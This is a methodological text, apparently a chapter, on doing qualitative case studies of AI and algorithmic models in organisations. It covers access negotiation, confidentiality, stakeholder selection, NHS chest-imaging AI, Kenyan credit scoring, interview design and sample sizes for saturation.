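The fieldwork probably took place mainly in the first half of the 2010s, long before the journal received the article in September 2023 and published it in February 2026. Leonardi and Leavell thank DaJung Woo for collecting data, and *Collaboration Life Cycle* (Woo, 2017) is a doctoral dissertation on how organisations work together in urban planning. Grantome, a database of research funding, lists one of the article's two grants as an ethnographic project on computer simulation in three fields, including urban planning, with a budget that ran from June 2011 to June 2015. Leavell has said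 that she became interested in the dataset as a doctoral student, and she presented a conference paper on simulation in urban planning in 2020. None of these sources gives exact dates for the fieldwork, and the other grant could have paid for later visits.

This affects how to read "AI" in the article. The grant's summary refers to "advanced, computer-based simulations" from an earlier decade, not the chatbots that a reader in 2026 might picture planners using. The summary also mentions earlier research suggesting that lay users believe a simulation when it looks realistic. Ocean fits that expectation, but Mountain adds more to existing knowledge because it suggests that experts with the same software can prevent the effect.

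### Negotiating entry

Choosing an ideal pair of organisations is of little use if neither grants access. Keutel and Mellis first approached a single company. After a couple of months and many meetings with its managers, they learned that the company had no suitable project. They then contacted many companies at once, and they recommend that others do so from the beginning.

Researchers next need a sponsor inside the organisation who wants the study to happen and has enough influence to help. Keutel and Mellis call this person a champion. Theirs was a middle manager at the insurance company, who went with them to meetings with project leaders, explained why the study was useful to the company and persuaded sceptical colleagues in private. Keutel and Mellis warn that some people only pretend to support a study, so researchers should test a champion's support before relying on it.

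Managers want to know what the organisation will gain. Keutel and Mellis cut their presentation from 20 slides to seven, most of them about benefits. Darke and colleagues describe a study of international firms in which each participating firm received a short assessment of its own infrastructure and a summary of lessons from the others. Within eight months of the site visits, the researchers also sent the firms a paper written for practitioners.

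A researcher who keeps adjusting the question until an organisation agrees to it can end up doing that organisation's consultancy. A bank, for example, may welcome a study of why its consultants distrust a lending model but refuse one of whether the model treats borrowers fairly. According to Darke and colleagues, consultants aim to produce results for the sponsor alone, while a case study should also interest other researchers and practitioners.

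Researchers should settle confidentiality, the naming of people and organisations, and publication rights before fieldwork begins. For a study of a model, the data agreement should list the records the researcher will need, such as past scores, overrides, version changes and later outcomes. It should also state where the researcher may keep these records and what happens to material already collected if the organisation withdraws.

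Researchers should bargain hardest over publication rights. A host can reasonably ask to check a draft for factual mistakes and trade secrets within a fixed period, say 30 days, but a right to approve the conclusions lets it remove the findings it likes least. A researcher is usually better off elsewhere if the host insists on that right, or if it pays for the study and can stop paying halfway through.

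### People who did not negotiate

The manager who signs the agreement cannot consent on behalf of the staff. Keutel and Mellis report that their champion told project teams they were expected to take part, which helped the researchers gain access. But an employee who hears this from management may feel unable to refuse. Once inside, the researchers saw that the champion's presence could put people under pressure, so they rarely involved him in data collection. They still had lunch with him every week, however, and staff who noticed might well have wondered what they discussed.

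A researcher can reduce this pressure by asking each person separately, away from managers, and by never telling managers who declined. The caseworker in the child-protection agency might fear that her remarks about "history scores" would count against her at her next appraisal. Before the interview, the researcher should tell her who will read the transcript, and that a false name will not hide her from colleagues if no one else in the office could have told the story. The researcher can change minor details, combine accounts from several caseworkers or leave the story out.

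Participants soon press researchers to break their promises of confidentiality. At the insurance company, project members asked Keutel and Mellis for their opinions of colleagues and tried to find out what others had told them. The researchers refused to answer, and found that people mostly trusted them more afterwards.

Consent also becomes less meaningful when participants forget that researchers are present, as some of the project team did after a while. To avoid missing data, Keutel and Mellis checked key members' online calendars for meetings that nobody had mentioned to them, and asked the organiser each time whether they could attend. Asking also gave people another chance to refuse. Their access to key members' emails raises a harder problem, since anyone who wrote to those members became part of the study, perhaps without knowing it.

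Patients, borrowers and families appear in files and are discussed in meetings, and most will never hear of the study. The researcher should collect only the information about them that the research question requires. That can mean reading files on site, writing field notes without names, and having the organisation remove identifying details before any records leave the building. Removing names may not be enough, because a rare illness or an unusual combination of dates can identify a person. The ethics committee at the researcher's university and the organisation's data protection staff need to approve these arrangements, and the legal requirements differ between countries.

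The hardest promise for a researcher to keep is confidentiality when someone is in danger. A neighbour might say in an interview that a violent former partner has moved back in with a family, and the next morning the researcher might watch a caseworker who doesn't know this close the family's referral. The researcher should tell the caseworker at once, then the supervisor, and an outside authority if neither acts. In some places the law requires a report. Keutel and Mellis aimed to influence events as little as possible, which is sound in a study of software projects but could leave a child in danger here.

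Before the first interview, the researcher has to plan for learning that someone is in serious danger. The consent form should tell participants that confidentiality ends in that case, and the agreement with the host organisation must leave the researcher free to report the danger. A researcher who intervenes should record the intervention in the notes and not treat what the caseworker did next as an ordinary decision.

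Slower harm calls for more caution. If a researcher notices that a model seems to score applicants from one district unusually low, no one is in immediate danger, and the researcher may have misunderstood the data. It makes sense to consult the ethics committee first and then take the evidence to someone in the organisation with the power to investigate. If the researcher merely disagrees with a caseworker's judgement, it is usually better to ask about it later, because the caseworker probably knows more about the family.

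### Nine months in Nairobi

Getting access to the people who build a model is often harder than getting access to those who use it. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) is a study of how companies in Nairobi, Kenya, develop credit scoring for digital loans. Mwesigwa, who is from Uganda, lived in Nairobi from February to November 2025 and had already followed the city's technology scene for over a decade as a journalist.

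A senior researcher at a startup the study calls Moonshot made the first contact, writing to Mwesigwa on LinkedIn out of interest in Mwesigwa's earlier work on mobile money. Moonshot built risk assessment products for lenders and had between 10 and 20 staff. The three other startups in the study each had fewer than 10. Most of their employees worked remotely and gathered in the city only every other month, so Mwesigwa could not observe daily work in an office. He had permission to observe some work sessions, company events and visits to banks that the startups hoped to work with, but these observations were irregular and often informal.

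He therefore treated the city's credit-scoring scene as the field, much as Do-Ngoc and Carmel did with anti-trafficking. He attended 11 technology events and conducted 32 interviews with 30 people, 24 of them online. Thirteen worked in AI and data, and the rest came from finance, consulting, policy and regulation, and development and investment.

Even people who talked to the researcher were guarded. Some had signed non-disclosure agreements and were vague about their own work, but tried to find out what he knew, presumably about their competitors. A researcher in this position has information he could trade, but passing on even a little gossip would betray the people who confided in him.

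Access to developers is worth the trouble, because it let him learn things that a loan officer who sees only the final score could hardly have told him. Many participants regarded "SMS scraping" as the best source of data on people without a credit history. The software reads the text messages on a borrower's phone, including receipts for mobile payments, and uses them to assess risk. One chief executive explained that text messages serve the same purpose in Kenya as emailed receipts do in the United States.

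Public events also filled some gaps. At a workshop on sharing financial data, representatives of banks and telephone companies argued against giving up data they had spent heavily to acquire. Over a meal there, someone from a startup boasted that it had more data on small businesses than the official credit bureaus did. The boast shows that people in the business treated private data as a source of prestige, though it doesn't prove how much data the startup had.

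Mwesigwa and colleagues conclude that a credit score depends on continuous work to make data, models and business aims fit together. Developers adapt the models to Kenyan conditions, and lending also changes to suit the models.

One startup also supplied an anonymised dataset with more than 80,000 rows and over 260 features, along with a private report and a pitch deck. This is unusually generous, but the material needs careful handling because a company chooses which data to hand over and a pitch deck is a sales document. With so many features per row, a borrower could also be recognisable without a name.

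### Who refuses, and how a reader can tell

Moonshot's researcher thought human-centred research was important to the company. A lender that expected to look bad would have had less reason to write to Mwesigwa. Critics have accused digital lenders in Kenya of charging more than 100 per cent interest a year and shaming borrowers in public, and such lenders could reasonably fear what an ethnographer would write. The four startups may therefore be more open, or more confident, than the rest of the industry. Because the article deals mainly with startups, telephone companies and banks, borrowers also have little chance to correct its account.

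Organisations in any field may grant or refuse access according to how a study would make them look. A hospital whose diagnostic model works well gains good publicity from a study, while one that has quietly switched its model off, or is being sued over it, has good reason to say it is too busy to take part. If enough hospitals behave this way, published case studies will cover models that staff have adapted to and leave out the failures. Even after access is granted, a manager can skew the study by steering the researcher towards the best-run team.

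Readers can look for signs of this in the methods section. The most useful sign is an account of who turned the researcher down. Mwesigwa and colleagues disclose that a startup approached them first and that one person declined an interview. Keutel and Mellis describe the company where they failed to get access. A study that mentions no refusals may have had none, but more often the researchers didn't count them.

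It also helps to know who chose the site and the participants. Of the 14 people interviewed in Do-Ngoc and Carmel, the researchers reached six through professional connections, five through referrals from other interviewees, and only three independently. People reached through the same network may share similar views. But the sample included projects that had ended or been discontinued, which is a good sign, because researchers cannot learn why some systems fail by studying only those that work.

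Other warning signs are a host that paid for the research or approved the text, and quotations in which nobody inside the organisation complains. A reader can also compare the study with what is publicly known. If newspapers reported a strike over a hospital's model and the case study omits it, either the researcher did not ask about it or someone declined to answer.

Researchers who suspect such a gap can approach people whom the organisation does not control, such as former employees, union representatives, regulators, and borrowers or patients. These people have their own biases, and a former employee who left after a quarrel may exaggerate. But they can talk about a system that the organisation would rather not discuss.

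## Deciding whose accounts to collect

A bank asked to recommend interviewees might suggest the project manager, a data scientist and a few loan officers who like the new model, but probably not a borrower who was refused a loan. Researchers should therefore draw up their own list of stakeholders before they see the organisation's, and ask about any differences.

The management scholar Edward Freeman introduced the term "stakeholder" to organisational research in 1984. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) gives a wide and a narrow definition from this tradition. The wide definition includes everyone who can affect an organisation's pursuit of its purpose or be affected by it. The narrow one includes only those without whose support the organisation would not exist. It would leave out an applicant refused by a bank, who has a great deal at stake but whose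 support the bank can do without. The wide definition suits this research better, but it has no clear limit. Ajmani and colleagues ask whether everyone is a stakeholder in an AI system that is open to the public.

### From the purchase to the consequences

One way to list the people whose accounts to collect is to follow a decision from whoever proposed the model to the last person affected by the result. Suppose a bank buys a model to score small-loan applications but lets its loan officers override the score.

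The list starts with whoever at the bank wanted the model and whoever approved the money for it, since they may have had different reasons. Next come the supplier's developers, who decided what the model would predict, and the data workers who labelled, cleaned or typed in the records it learned from. The list also includes whoever set the score below which officers should normally refuse a loan, the officers who use the score, and the supervisors who review their overrides. Compliance staff and a regulator belong on it too, as they may check whether the arrangement is lawful. The decision subjects are the applicants, including those who got a loan.

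The list should include people who see what happens after the decision. A debt adviser, for example, may meet borrowers who received loans they could not repay, and whom the officers never saw again. It also helps to consider people the model never assesses, such as those who don't apply because they expect a refusal.

Researchers don't have time to interview all these people, so a workable rule is to keep a group if its account could change the answer to the research question. They could probably leave the debt adviser out of a study of why officers override scores, but not out of a study of whether the model has improved lending.

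People with only an indirect connection to an AI system are the easiest to forget. Ajmani and colleagues use the term secondary stakeholders for people who influence AI systems and are influenced by them, but have no direct contract with one. They interviewed 12 people, three each from four groups: researchers, developers, activists and data workers. Some had more than one role, such as a woman who became an activist after a frustrating time as a data worker. The team stopped at 12 because they judged that they had reached saturation, the point at which new material stops adding relevant concepts. Three people can reveal a problem that comes with a role, but they are unlikely to cover the range of views within it.

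### Power, legitimacy and urgency

Many researchers order a long list of stakeholders by the three attributes in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997). A group has power if it can get its way with the organisation, legitimacy if people accept its claim as a proper one, and urgency if the claim is important and cannot wait. According to the theory, managers give a group more attention the more of these attributes they think it has.

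Mitchell and colleagues' theory describes which stakeholders managers notice, so a researcher who uses it to decide whom to interview will tend to copy the managers' priorities. For example, an applicant who needs a loan to pay this month's rent has a legitimate and urgent claim but almost no power over the bank. Mitchell and colleagues call such stakeholders "dependent" because they need somebody more powerful to take up their cause.

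A researcher who has time for 20 interviews and ranks the groups by power could use all of them on the board, the regulator, the supplier and the managers. The study might then explain well why the bank bought the model, without revealing that refused applicants thought one refusal barred them for life. The researcher would be unable to notice the gap, because nobody in the sample would have known about it.

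Power is still worth recording because it helps explain who set the cut-off and whose complaints changed it. But the three attributes are more useful for checking a sample than for ranking the people in it. The researcher can look for groups with legitimate, urgent claims and little power, and reserve some interviews for them before scheduling the rest. Some later scholars have argued that urgency does not help identify stakeholders and that the moral legitimacy of a claim should count most, a view that also supports including the refused applicant in the study.

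Groups can also gain power during a study, so a list of whose accounts to collect that was made in the first month of fieldwork may need changing by the sixth. Ajmani and colleagues mention the Hollywood writers who went on strike over the threat of AI to their jobs. The writers had no direct contract with the AI systems concerned, but they could stop work together.

### What each group thinks the model is for

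A researcher who collects accounts from several groups needs a way to compare them, and Orlikowski and Gash (1993) offer one in *Technological Frames*. A technological frame is the set of assumptions, expectations and knowledge that people use to make sense of a technology in their organisation. Individuals' frames differ, but members of a group tend to share core elements. Two groups' frames are congruent if they match on the main points, and Orlikowski and Gash expect trouble where they don't.

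Their example is the consulting firm where installing thousands of copies of Lotus Notes changed little. The study drew on 91 interviews conducted over five months in 1991, 59 with consultants and support staff and 32 with the firm's technologists. The chief information officer had decided within an hour of seeing the software that it was "a breakthrough product". The technologists assumed its value was obvious and people would learn it by using it, so they kept training to a minimum. They measured success by the number of users and servers.

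Many users knew little about Notes before it was installed. A few weeks beforehand, one believed that it put word processing into spreadsheets. Users judged the software by whether it brought in fees or clients. Senior consultants worried about who would see confidential information, while the technologists thought the firm's existing confidentiality rules were enough. Once the consultants had Notes, they used it mostly for email.

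The difference in frames helps explain this result, but lack of time is another possible reason. One manager had worked 600 hours of overtime that year and had no time to explore new software, which even a perfect understanding of Notes might not have changed.

Orlikowski and Gash compared the groups' views on three topics: what the technology is, why the organisation introduced it, and how people use it from day to day. They drew these topics from the interviews. Only two of the seven categories they had earlier taken from the literature appeared in the material. They had also expected managers and junior consultants to see Notes differently, but the two groups' views were not substantially different, partly because managers outside the technology department had played no part in buying it. A researcher's first division of people into groups is a guess, and the interviews may show that a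 different division is the important one.

The table applies the three questions to the bank's loan model. The answers are invented.

| Group | What is the model? | Why did the bank introduce it? | What happens in daily use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers who bought it | A way to apply one lending policy in every branch | To reduce defaults and staff time | Officers follow the score, with rare exceptions |
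| Supplier's developers | An estimate of the chance of default | To rank applicants more accurately | Officers correct the score when they know something it lacks |
| Loan officers | A verdict from head office | To keep an eye on officers | Officers avoid overrides because they have to justify them |
| Borrowers | Many don't know that it exists | Those who know assume it is there to turn people down | A refusal arrives without a reason they can act on |

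The developers in this example rely on officers to correct the model's mistakes, but the managers treat corrections as exceptions to policy. The officers have noticed this and stopped making them. A satisfaction survey might miss the conflict, because managers and developers are both content with the model. None of the four groups could have explained the situation alone. The borrowers have never heard of the model, which is also a finding, because it means they can't challenge its errors.

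A real table would need statements from several people to support each entry, and a note of who disagreed. It would still show only what people believe. If officers say that the bank introduced the model to watch them, the minutes of the meeting that approved it may record a different reason.

### Ten NHS networks

A large programme in the English National Health Service (NHS) shows how the people a study includes affect what it can find. In July 2023 the NHS launched a £21 million fund to help hospitals adopt AI tools that analyse chest X-rays and CT scans, including for signs of lung cancer. The fund covered 12 regional imaging networks and 66 of England's 124 acute Trusts, the organisations that run its hospitals. Each network chose the tools, and its Trusts then had to install them.

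Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, studied the programme from March to September 2024. Ten of the 12 networks took part. Of the other two, one had joined the programme late and one was having serious difficulties, and neither felt able to spare the time. The researchers collected material at network level in all ten networks, and in three of them they also studied two Trusts each in depth. They carried out 51 interviews, observed 57 activities (mostly governance meetings) and analysed 166 documents.

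The programme had expected networks to sign contracts by November 2023 and hospitals to start using the tools in December. The three networks studied in depth signed in March, May and September 2024. The first sites in the programme began using a tool in May 2024. The tools were in clinical use at 24 of the 66 Trusts by November 2024 and at 43 by June 2025.

People in different positions knew about different causes of delay. Members of the selection panels had to read large amounts of technical material, and some doubted their ability to tell one bid from another. Unsuccessful suppliers questioned the decisions in every network, and some brought legal challenges. Networks had no authority to sign contracts for Trusts. IT staff often had to connect the same tool separately at each Trust because the Trusts ran different systems, and each Trust wanted its safety and data protection paperwork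 on its own forms. Clinicians had to deal with all this during a busy winter. Researchers who interviewed only radiologists would probably have learned a lot about the workload but very little about the contracts.

Only three of the 51 interviews were with suppliers, although sixteen suppliers had bid and the networks chose two, so the losing bidders' side of the disputes is hard to judge. Ramsay and colleagues also acknowledge that they spoke to few people in each organisation and may have missed others there who were less positive about the programme.

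They interviewed no patients or carers in this phase, but they asked staff what they planned to tell patients. Four networks intended to use posters, leaflets or the media, one was considering contacting patients directly, one would tell only those who asked, and two had no plans to tell anyone. People at some meetings saw a chance to present the tools as a "good news story", but they also recognised that patients might find out about the AI from their own records. Because these accounts came from staff, they don't show whether patients would consider a leaflet enough.

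Ramsay and colleagues blame the tight timetable for this gap. Delays would have made patients' accounts of AI-supported care hard to collect anyway, because none of the three networks studied in depth began using its tool before July 2024. But patients could still have said whether they would want to know about the use of AI in their care. Three members of the public co-authored the study, which may have improved its questions, but advising on a study is different from having one's own experience studied.

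To fill the gap in the second phase, Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, planned to interview up to 18 patients and carers at three Trusts. They also planned to interview up to 50 staff there and elsewhere, including some from outside radiology, such as general practitioners (GPs) or emergency department staff.

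### What patients and outsiders add

Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*, included patients from the start. They studied one tool in five hospital departments, as part of a randomised trial of whether moving suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue speeds up lung cancer diagnosis. Between September 2022 and January 2024, they carried out 34 interviews with hospital staff, spoke to seven people at the company that made the tool, and held three focus groups with 14 patients and carers.

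Most of the delays that patients and carers described came before the X-ray, when a GP had dismissed the patient's symptoms. As one patient put it, "you'll never get the benefit of the AI unless the doctor actually sends you". A radiologist described another bottleneck after the X-ray, where doing some CT scans on the same day meant postponing others. The tool speeds up a step between these two. Researchers who had spoken only to its makers and users might have concluded only that it was fast. However, the study includes no interviews with GPs, so it gives only the patients' side of the missed referrals.

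The choice of patients also had limits. The researchers invited people diagnosed with lung cancer, and their friends and relatives. The listed diagnoses date from 2005 to 2022, and hospitals were still preparing to install the tool in September 2022, so few if any of these patients can have had their own X-ray sorted by it. The researchers also didn't invite people who had had a false alarm. Radiographers and radiologists worried that the tool would flag too many healthy lungs and lead to more CT scans, and a patient who had been scanned after a false alarm could have described the experience.

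Readers may find it hard to work out who was interviewed. The list of hospital participants adds up to 31 interviews instead of 34, the list of company staff has eight people instead of seven, and one quotation comes from a radiologist at a sixth site. These slips are small, but the count should be right in a study that depends on whose accounts it includes. Stavropoulou and colleagues also wanted to interview staff at two hospitals that had withdrawn before the tool arrived, but their ethics approval covered only the sites that used it. Other researchers can avoid this by asking in their original application for approval to interview staff at sites that drop out.

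Regulators and campaigners can add something else, as interviews about models at two Dutch banks show. One bank used machine learning to detect financial crime, and the other to choose which customers to email about investing. The researchers interviewed 11 people involved in the two projects, then seven outsiders from the data protection authority, the central bank and civil society organisations such as Amnesty International.

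Staff on the marketing project saw a human check as a way to reduce risk, but two of the campaigners warned that organisations use such checks to calm concerns without solving the problem. Another outsider described a case elsewhere in which somebody had combined two records of working hours, only one of which included preparation time, and the mismatch led to false accusations of fraud. The bank staff knew from experience that a change in the underlying data could disrupt a model, which most of the campaigners had never encountered.

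No customers of either bank took part. At the first bank, one model was meant to reduce false alarms, which staff saw as a way to save analysts' time. Nobody there mentioned that each false alarm also meant a customer was being investigated for a crime they had not committed. Although a campaigner can make that point in general terms, only a customer can describe what happened when the bank started asking questions.

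### Does wider consultation change anything?

Organisations that adopt a model also have to decide whom to consult, and researchers disagree about how much consultation helps. Supporters of wider participation argue that people with experience of a system know things its designers don't, and that a decision is more legitimate if the people it affects have had a say. Ajmani and colleagues cite research in which involving parents in the design of child-welfare models gave a fuller understanding of the models' possible failings.

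For *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) brought together 15 police participants, 11 community representatives and four academics for a day to assess 13 uses of AI in policing, with particular attention to racial bias. Mixed groups rated each use as low risk, medium risk or unacceptable. Only the prediction of reoffending was unacceptable to every group that rated it. These four groups objected to the idea itself, because arrest records carry bias into the prediction and because they doubted that it would prevent any crime. Some suggested asking what would help a person not to reoffend.

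Participants also noticed practical problems. For example, they pointed out that an officer who behaves badly can turn off their body camera, leaving no footage for software to search for misconduct. This is good evidence that a mixed group can find weaknesses early, but weaker evidence of legitimacy, because the researchers did not measure whether anyone trusted the police more afterwards. They also recruited mainly through a police programme on race and did not record the discussions.

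The participants also depended on what the organisers and the police told them. Most groups accepted live facial recognition for serious crimes, on conditions that included action against racial bias. In March 2026, after the workshop, Essex Police paused its use of the technology because a study it had commissioned found that the system performed significantly differently for Black people.

Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, argue that consultation can fail to address the central question. They analysed 22 documents about public technology in three American places, eight of them about Allegheny County's family-risk score. The county described community engagement as a priority and reported six meetings about the project. But the outsiders named in its evaluation were service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Families whose records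 went into the model do not appear as participants in any of the documents.

People at the meetings discussed whether the tool would collect new data about families. The county published an ethical review that focused mainly on accuracy and warned of "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure". Pandey and Saxena found no official document that addressed a more basic objection, that the model uses signs of poverty as signs of danger to a child. Brown and colleagues had reported that objection in 2019, based on research with affected families.

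Pandey and Saxena call the underlying problem a "legibility trap". An agency can account only for the participation it has recorded, and it decides what to record before anyone speaks. The format of its records has room for a suggestion about data security but not for a demand to abandon the model, and holding more meetings would produce more records of the same kind.

Pandey and Saxena's evidence is weak for this argument because documents can show what the county wrote down, but not everything that people said. They say they included one community document for each place, yet all eight of the Allegheny documents they list are official or commissioned. At least one person close to the model had also heard the objection about poverty, since Vaithianathan, the first author of the county's report on developing the model, co-authored Brown's study. That study came out three years after the county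 started using the tool, so the objection may have come too late to affect the design. Interviews with the developers could establish how they responded to it, if at all.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. The policing workshop's form had a box for "do not deploy", and the groups used it, which suggests that people will question a system's premise if given a place to do so. But the workshop had no power over any police force, and Pandey and Saxena's main concern is what happens after people object. They point to Oakland, California, where the city council must consider a privacy commission's recommendation before it approves surveillance technology. Even there, a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents from the commission, which had nine volunteer members and no full-time staff.

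Pandey and Saxena say that a single well-designed consultation would refute their argument if it gave a community real control over a working public system without any outside legal authority. They found none in the research they reviewed. Three places are too few to show that no such consultation exists, but the challenge is fair, and a case study would be a good way to take it up.

A researcher's own questions can create the same problem. If the researcher asks refused borrowers only how the bank could improve the model, the transcripts will contain suggestions for improvement and no objections to its use. The researcher should also ask whether the bank ought to use the model at all. If a borrower says no, the researcher should then find out whether they told the bank, who heard them, and whether that person could have done anything about it.

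## Interviewing people about decisions

Researchers who want to know how a model affects decisions ask about particular decisions before asking for opinions. If they ask a loan officer whether she trusts the bank's model, she will give an opinion, perhaps that it is fine for simple cases, but they will not learn what she did when the model gave a low score to a customer she had known for years. An officer who overrides the model every week and one who has never done so could both say that they mostly trust it.

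Most of these case studies use semi-structured interviews. The researcher prepares a guide of main questions, but can change their order and follow up on what the person says. *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) followed standard advice in its guide for interviewing university students about getting help with their studies. The guide moved from concrete experiences to feelings and then to general reflections. Each part opened with a yes-or-no question to establish that the student had a relevant experience to describe. Asking about experiences before general reflections matters because an officer who has just said that she always uses her own judgement may then look for a story that supports this claim.

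A guide for an hour-long interview with a loan officer could start with a few minutes on the officer's job and training. The next 25 minutes would go to one recent application, and another 15 to one that went differently, such as a case where the officer agreed with the score. The interview would end with the officer's opinions about the model and a question about what the interviewer should have asked. Under each main question, the researcher writes a few follow-ups, such as "What was on the screen at that point?" and "How did you find that out?" Trying the guide on two or three people usually exposes questions that nobody can answer.

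| Weak question | What is wrong with it | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| Do you trust the model? | It asks for an attitude, and "trust" could mean several things | Tell me about the last application you finished. When did you first look at the score? |
| Does the score influence you, and do you ever override it? | It contains two questions, and the first asks officers to work out the causes of their own behaviour | Think of the last time a score surprised you. What did you do next? |
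| Did you override it because the model lacks local knowledge? | It supplies the answer | Take me through what happened between opening this application and deciding on it. |

An officer who has to justify overrides at work can hear even "Why did you approve it?" as an accusation. Asking what happened next often brings out her reasons without making her defend herself.

### Incidents, files and invented cases

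The critical incident technique, which the psychologist John Flanagan described in 1954, collects accounts of particular events. The interviewer asks about the situation, what the person did and what the consequences were. A child-protection caseworker might describe how she closed a referral despite a high risk score, and how the family was referred again a month later after a child was injured. The technique is good for learning how rare but serious mistakes happen, or how somebody prevented one. But people remember dramatic events best, so a researcher who collected only these accounts might conclude that caseworkers constantly disagree with the score, when on most days they glance at it and move on.

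Walking through a recent file is better for ordinary decisions. The researcher and the caseworker go through the file together in order, using the dates and notes to jog the caseworker's memory. The researcher should choose the file, for example by taking the last referral that scored above the cut-off, because people asked to pick their own often pick a tidy one. It also helps to ask the caseworker what she remembers before opening the file. Otherwise she may see that she ticked "historical information" and build her explanation around that. Knowing how the case turned out may also affect what she says.

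A vignette is a short invented case that the researcher presents to every interviewee. Half the caseworkers could read about a hungry seven-year-old with a score of 15, and the other half about the same child with a score of 16, the agency's cut-off. Because the family is the same, differences between the answers are easier to interpret than they would be if caseworkers were discussing real files. People may also say what "some colleagues" would do with an invented family when they wouldn't admit to doing it themselves. But caseworkers reading a vignette have no queue of other referrals and no supervisor who has to countersign, so their answers are better evidence of what they consider a proper response than of what they do at work.

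### The consultants at Main Finance

Strich and colleagues interviewed people at Main Finance and its supplier between January and December 2019, about two years after the launch of the fully automated lending software. The software, which they call CleverLoan, scores loan applicants on facts such as income, debts and marital status, and revises its criteria as repayment records come in.

The researchers interviewed 39 loan consultants, 14 managers at the bank and 11 people at the supplier. Such breakdowns are worth checking, because the University of Passau's *When artificial intelligence puts the question of meaning to loan consultants* gives the number of consultants as 60. The researchers asked consultants how the software had changed their work, what they had gained and lost, and how they now saw their profession. They asked managers what the bank had wanted from the software and how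 they thought the consultants felt about it.

Consultants who had granted loans before the software arrived had needed special training and enjoyed high status. They recalled being "creative artists" and problem solvers, and one compared the job to being a mayor or a pastor. After losing the authority to decide on loans, one felt like a "data entry assistant". Other consultants had come from reception or the service desk, or were new to the bank, and could do the job only because the software made the decisions. They felt that the software had given them a profession, and one was glad that "you can't actually make mistakes" any more.

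Strich and colleagues noticed these opposed reactions while analysing the transcripts, and then found that previous experience of lending was what separated them.

The experienced consultants had four ways of protecting their sense of their role. They used the software's alerts to approach customers before money ran short, and they put more effort into selling other products, where they still had some freedom. They also stressed that they could handle complicated customers much better than their new colleagues could. Finally, although nobody at the bank could formally override the software, some of them got around it by falsifying data. One explained that changing a customer's time in Germany from one year to two could turn a refusal into an approval, because the software didn't necessarily check it.

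The newer consultants strengthened their position in three ways. They showed customers the refusal on the screen and presented it as the software's decision. They followed the software's automatically generated guidelines, which helped them sound well informed. When they were unsure of something, they asked the supplier through a live chat so that their colleagues would not find out.

The interviews established that some consultants falsified data, but not how many did so or how often. The supplier had better evidence. Its former chief executive said it could see when a consultant changed an entry after a refusal, and that it tolerated this "to a certain degree". The logs could have shown how many such changes there were, but not the reason for each one, and some were corrections of honest typing errors. Records could also have settled a discrepancy about the rule. According to the article,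 the software refused people who had lived in Germany for less than six months, but the consultant who described the trick put the limit at a year.

Strich and colleagues also acknowledge that they captured only a "snapshot". Everything they report about how consultants used to see their role comes from what people remembered in 2019. Someone who has lost the power to grant loans may remember feeling more like a mayor than they did at the time, and the researchers had no interviews from before the launch to compare with these memories.

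Strich and colleagues report that default rates fell and profits rose after the bank introduced the software, but they give no figures, and consultants' accounts could not have established either claim. The researchers also visited sites, attended meetings and read internal reports, but they did not interview customers. One consultant described inviting customers to a consultation after learning from the software that they had applied for a loan at another bank. The researchers class this as consulting with foresight, but a customer might have found it intrusive.

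### How many interviews are enough

Strich and colleagues stopped interviewing when further interviews brought no new insights. Such claims of saturation are easy to make and hard to check, so it helps to know what researchers are likely to learn from a given number of interviews.

Suppose that a share *p* of a bank's loan officers would raise a theme, such as falsifying data, in an interview. If *n* officers are chosen at random, the chance that none of them raises it is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of hearing it at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If one officer in ten would raise the theme, 12 interviews give a 72 per cent chance of hearing it, and 22 interviews give 90 per cent.

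| Share who would raise the theme | Chance of hearing it in 12 interviews | Chance in 22 interviews | Interviews needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46% | 68% | 45 |
| 10% | 72% | 90% | 22 |
| 20% | 93% | 99% | 11 |
| 30% | 99% | over 99.9% | 7 |

A small sample is therefore quite good at finding common themes and poor at finding rare ones. It is also more likely to miss at least one theme than it might seem from the table. If there are ten unrelated themes, each of which one officer in ten would raise, 22 interviews have only a 35 per cent chance of uncovering all of them. Because *p* is the share of officers who would raise a theme, it can be much smaller than the share the theme applies to. If one officer in five falsifies data but only a quarter of those would admit it, *p* is 5 per cent.

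The formula assumes that every interview is an independent random draw from the same population, but purposive sampling is deliberately non-random. A researcher who seeks out officers with many overrides will probably hear about overriding much sooner than the formula predicts. Referrals from earlier interviewees can have the opposite effect. If a manager picks the interviewees and leaves out everyone who complains, the chance of hearing a complaint may be close to zero however many interviews follow. The formula is still useful as a warning against treating the fact that nobody mentioned something in a dozen interviews as evidence that it doesn't happen.

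Researchers have also studied saturation empirically, by going back through completed interviews to see when new material stopped appearing. Tutar, Erden and Şentürk (2025) review this literature in *Q-Sat AI* and report that Guest and colleagues (2006) thought 6 to 12 interviews might be enough for a general qualitative project. Later researchers distinguished code saturation, when no new topics appear, from meaning saturation, when further interviews add nothing substantial to the researcher's understanding of those topics. Tutar and colleagues cite an estimate of about 24 interviews for meaning saturation. A researcher might learn from the first few interviews that officers worry about audits, but need many more to understand what an audit means to a new officer and to one close to retirement.

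The number of interviews needed also depends on how varied the people are and how broad the questions are, and it can differ between groups within one study. Strich and colleagues may have heard all that loan consultants had to say after interviewing 39 of them, but they interviewed only one salesperson at the supplier. Claims of saturation would be more informative if researchers reported, for each group, how many new codes (labels for passages) the last few interviews added.

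Some interpretivists object to the whole idea. Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, who developed a widely used method of thematic analysis, argue that the decision to stop is a judgement that depends on the purpose of the analysis, and that no mechanical threshold can replace it. On their view, researchers produce themes through interpretation rather than finding them in the transcripts, so another reading could always produce more. This is persuasive for a concept such as "inherited risk", which depends on the researcher's theory, but less so for a factual matter such as whether officers change customers' data, where a researcher who stops too early can miss something.

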